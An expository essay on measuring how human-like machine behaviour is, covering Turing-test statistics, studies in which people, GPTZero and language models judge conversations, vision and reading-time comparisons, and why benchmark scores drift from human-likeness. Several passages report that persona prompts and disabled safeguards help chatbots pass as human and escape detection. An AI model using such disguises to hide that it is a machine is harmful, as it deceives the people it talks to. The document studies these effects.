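Halving a small difference between machine and human behaviour roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. A machine whose behaviour is close to people's can therefore still be told apart from them with enough observations. The two are strictly indistinguishable only if the distance between their distributions of behaviour is zero, which no finite test can prove.

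A short test can miss even a large difference in one habit. Jones and Bergen's interrogators saw about four messages from each witness in the short games and eleven in the long ones. If one kind of witness showed a habit in 70% of messages and the other in 50%, the best possible judge of a single conversation would identify the witness correctly 67% of the time after four messages and 76% after eleven.

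Real messages show many habits at once, such as length, punctuation and choice of words. A judge who could track 100 independent habits, each differing by two percentage points, would need 68 messages instead of 6,800. Habits are correlated in practice, so the reduction would be smaller, but it helps explain why software can find differences that people miss.

A judge's success also puts a lower limit on the distance, which must be at least 2a − 1 if the judge is right with probability a on an even mixture of human and machine behaviour. The distance could still be large if the judge fails to tell them apart.

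### Machines as judges

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations. Each pair was one interrogator's conversations with a person and with a machine. The original interrogators had been right about 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects machine-written text, was right about 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% and GPT-5.5 about 76%.

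GPTZero was right 77% of the time when judging the witnesses' messages from a single conversation. By the formula above, the distance between the human conversations and this mixture of machine conversations is at least 0.55, even though the people in the experiment could hardly tell them apart.

The persona prompt made machines harder to identify for language models as well as for people. Human accuracy fell from 69% against machines without a persona to 40% against machines with one, and Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It relies on how probable each word would be for a language model, and slang and a made-up background apparently do little to disguise that.

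GPTZero classified ELIZA correctly only 59% of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 did so every time. ELIZA's clumsy replies are obviously mechanical, but they lack the statistical patterns of a language model. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have learned from those models' writing, so newer imitators might be harder to detect.

Machine judges can also fail to recognise other AIs. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a study at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models each questioned a hidden partner. The models recognised another AI in 3 of 49 tests when it had minimal instructions, and never when it had a detailed persona. They correctly identified people in 123 of 140 tests, so they answered "human" nearly every time. These models dated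 from around mid-2025 and judged one partner at a time. Hager and colleagues' judges were mostly newer and knew that exactly one conversation in each pair was human, so they couldn't give the same answer for both.

### Captions, eye movements and scores

Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026). The six tasks were describing a picture, associating words, conversing, naming a picture's main colour, naming the objects in it, and looking around it. In most of the tests, a judge saw a single response and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The laboratory's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives detailed results for 1,916 human judges and for simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

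The table shows average accuracy on human and machine responses, where guessing would score 50%:

| Task | Human judges | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 57% | 78% |
| Conversation | 57% | 66%, from one sentence |
| Naming objects | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

The classifiers also did better on word association, though people were better at judging answers about colour. More training explains part of the classifiers' advantage. When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on as few picture descriptions as they had used to train people, people did better.

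The laboratory also compared human-likeness with ordinary benchmark scores for describing pictures. The two were barely related, even though the benchmark scores measure how well a machine's description matches descriptions that people wrote. A model called GIT had a higher score than one called BLIP, but judges mistook BLIP's descriptions for human ones more often.

In conversations between two machines, judges took Blenderbot, an early chatbot from Facebook, for a person 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to each other. ChatGPT-3.5, a far more capable system, passed as human slightly less often than Blenderbot. Yet the trained classifier found Blenderbot the easiest machine to detect. One system can therefore seem more human than another while behaving less like people.

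### Seeing shapes and making the same mistakes

In vision, networks became more human-like for a time as they improved. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2019) used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for a much larger network, although nobody had trained it specifically to prefer shapes.

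Networks' errors have changed more slowly. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on one million to one billion pictures. The best networks outperformed people on most of the tests with distorted or unusual pictures, but they still got different pictures wrong than people did. Networks of very different designs mostly failed on the same pictures. In many cases, a training set ten to a thousand times larger brought a network's errors closer to people's.

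Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that networks matched primate vision more closely as they went from poor to good at recognising objects. As networks approach and pass human accuracy, the match has levelled off and on some measures got worse. The researchers suspect that the networks have found visual strategies that primates don't use. The comparison is mostly correlational, since high-scoring networks also differ from older ones in design and training data. The findings don't rule out that different training could raise accuracy and human-likeness together.

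A study at York University in Toronto suggests that even a good match between a neural network and a brain can be one-sided. Researchers usually test whether a network's internal activity can predict the activity of neurons in a brain, according to Rambler's *ИИ все еще не похож на мозг, показала обратная проверка*, a Russian news report. Kohitij Kar and his colleagues also tested the reverse, and found that the neurons predicted much of the networks' activity poorly. They didn't find this problem when they used neurons in one brain to predict neurons in another. The networks therefore seem to use features of pictures that brains don't.

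This is evidence about internal processes, not behaviour. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that human-like output doesn't show that a model processes language as a brain does. As with Centaur, a difference in internal processes matters here only if it leads to different behaviour in new situations.

### Reading times

As Oh and Linzen described, the match between language models and human reading times also improved and then got worse. An earlier paper by Oh and Schuler (2023), which asked why larger models match reading times less well than smaller ones, traced much of the problem to names. Larger models predict names better than readers do, so the reading times estimated from these models are too short for names.

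The reversal probably began after models became better than people at predicting the next word, which people do badly, so lowering the loss further moved the models away from human performance.

### Below and above the human level

As a machine becomes more accurate, its behaviour can become more like people's and then less like it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 90% of people get it right. If a machine is right with probability a, its total variation distance from people is |0.9 − a|. This distance falls from 0.4 to 0 as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then increases to 0.1 as a reaches 1.

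If only 60% of people get a question right, a perfect machine is 0.4 away from them, while a machine that answers at random is only 0.1 away. As benchmarks get harder, they include more such questions, so rising scores increasingly mean moving away from ordinary human behaviour.

Scores and human-likeness should therefore rise together as long as most of the difference between machines and people comes from errors that only machines make. Once most of the remaining difference comes from errors that only people make, higher scores should no longer make machines more human-like. The calculation covers only behaviour that the benchmark scores. A benchmark gives no points for typing in lower case, clicking on pictures in a human order or preferring small talk, so higher scores needn't make machines more human-like in these ways. Rmus and colleagues found such differences even in tasks where people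 and AI agents scored equally.

Many developers want a system to be capable without behaving like a person. A company that buys accounting software doesn't want it to make as many mistakes as an accountant, and most chatbot users want to know that they're talking to a chatbot. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make this clear in most cases. Some people do want a close imitation, including psychologists who simulate participants, fraudsters and makers of game characters.

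Developers sometimes deliberately train models to behave less like people. In one live test, Zhang and colleagues had judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges identified the machine every time. It sometimes said that it was an AI program and couldn't answer a question, which gave it away. When the researchers switched to a version of Meta's LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, the judges started making mistakes. The two models differ in other ways, so the safeguards may not account for the whole change. But if developers have trained a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, its failure to pass as human is not evidence that gradient descent couldn't have made it pass.
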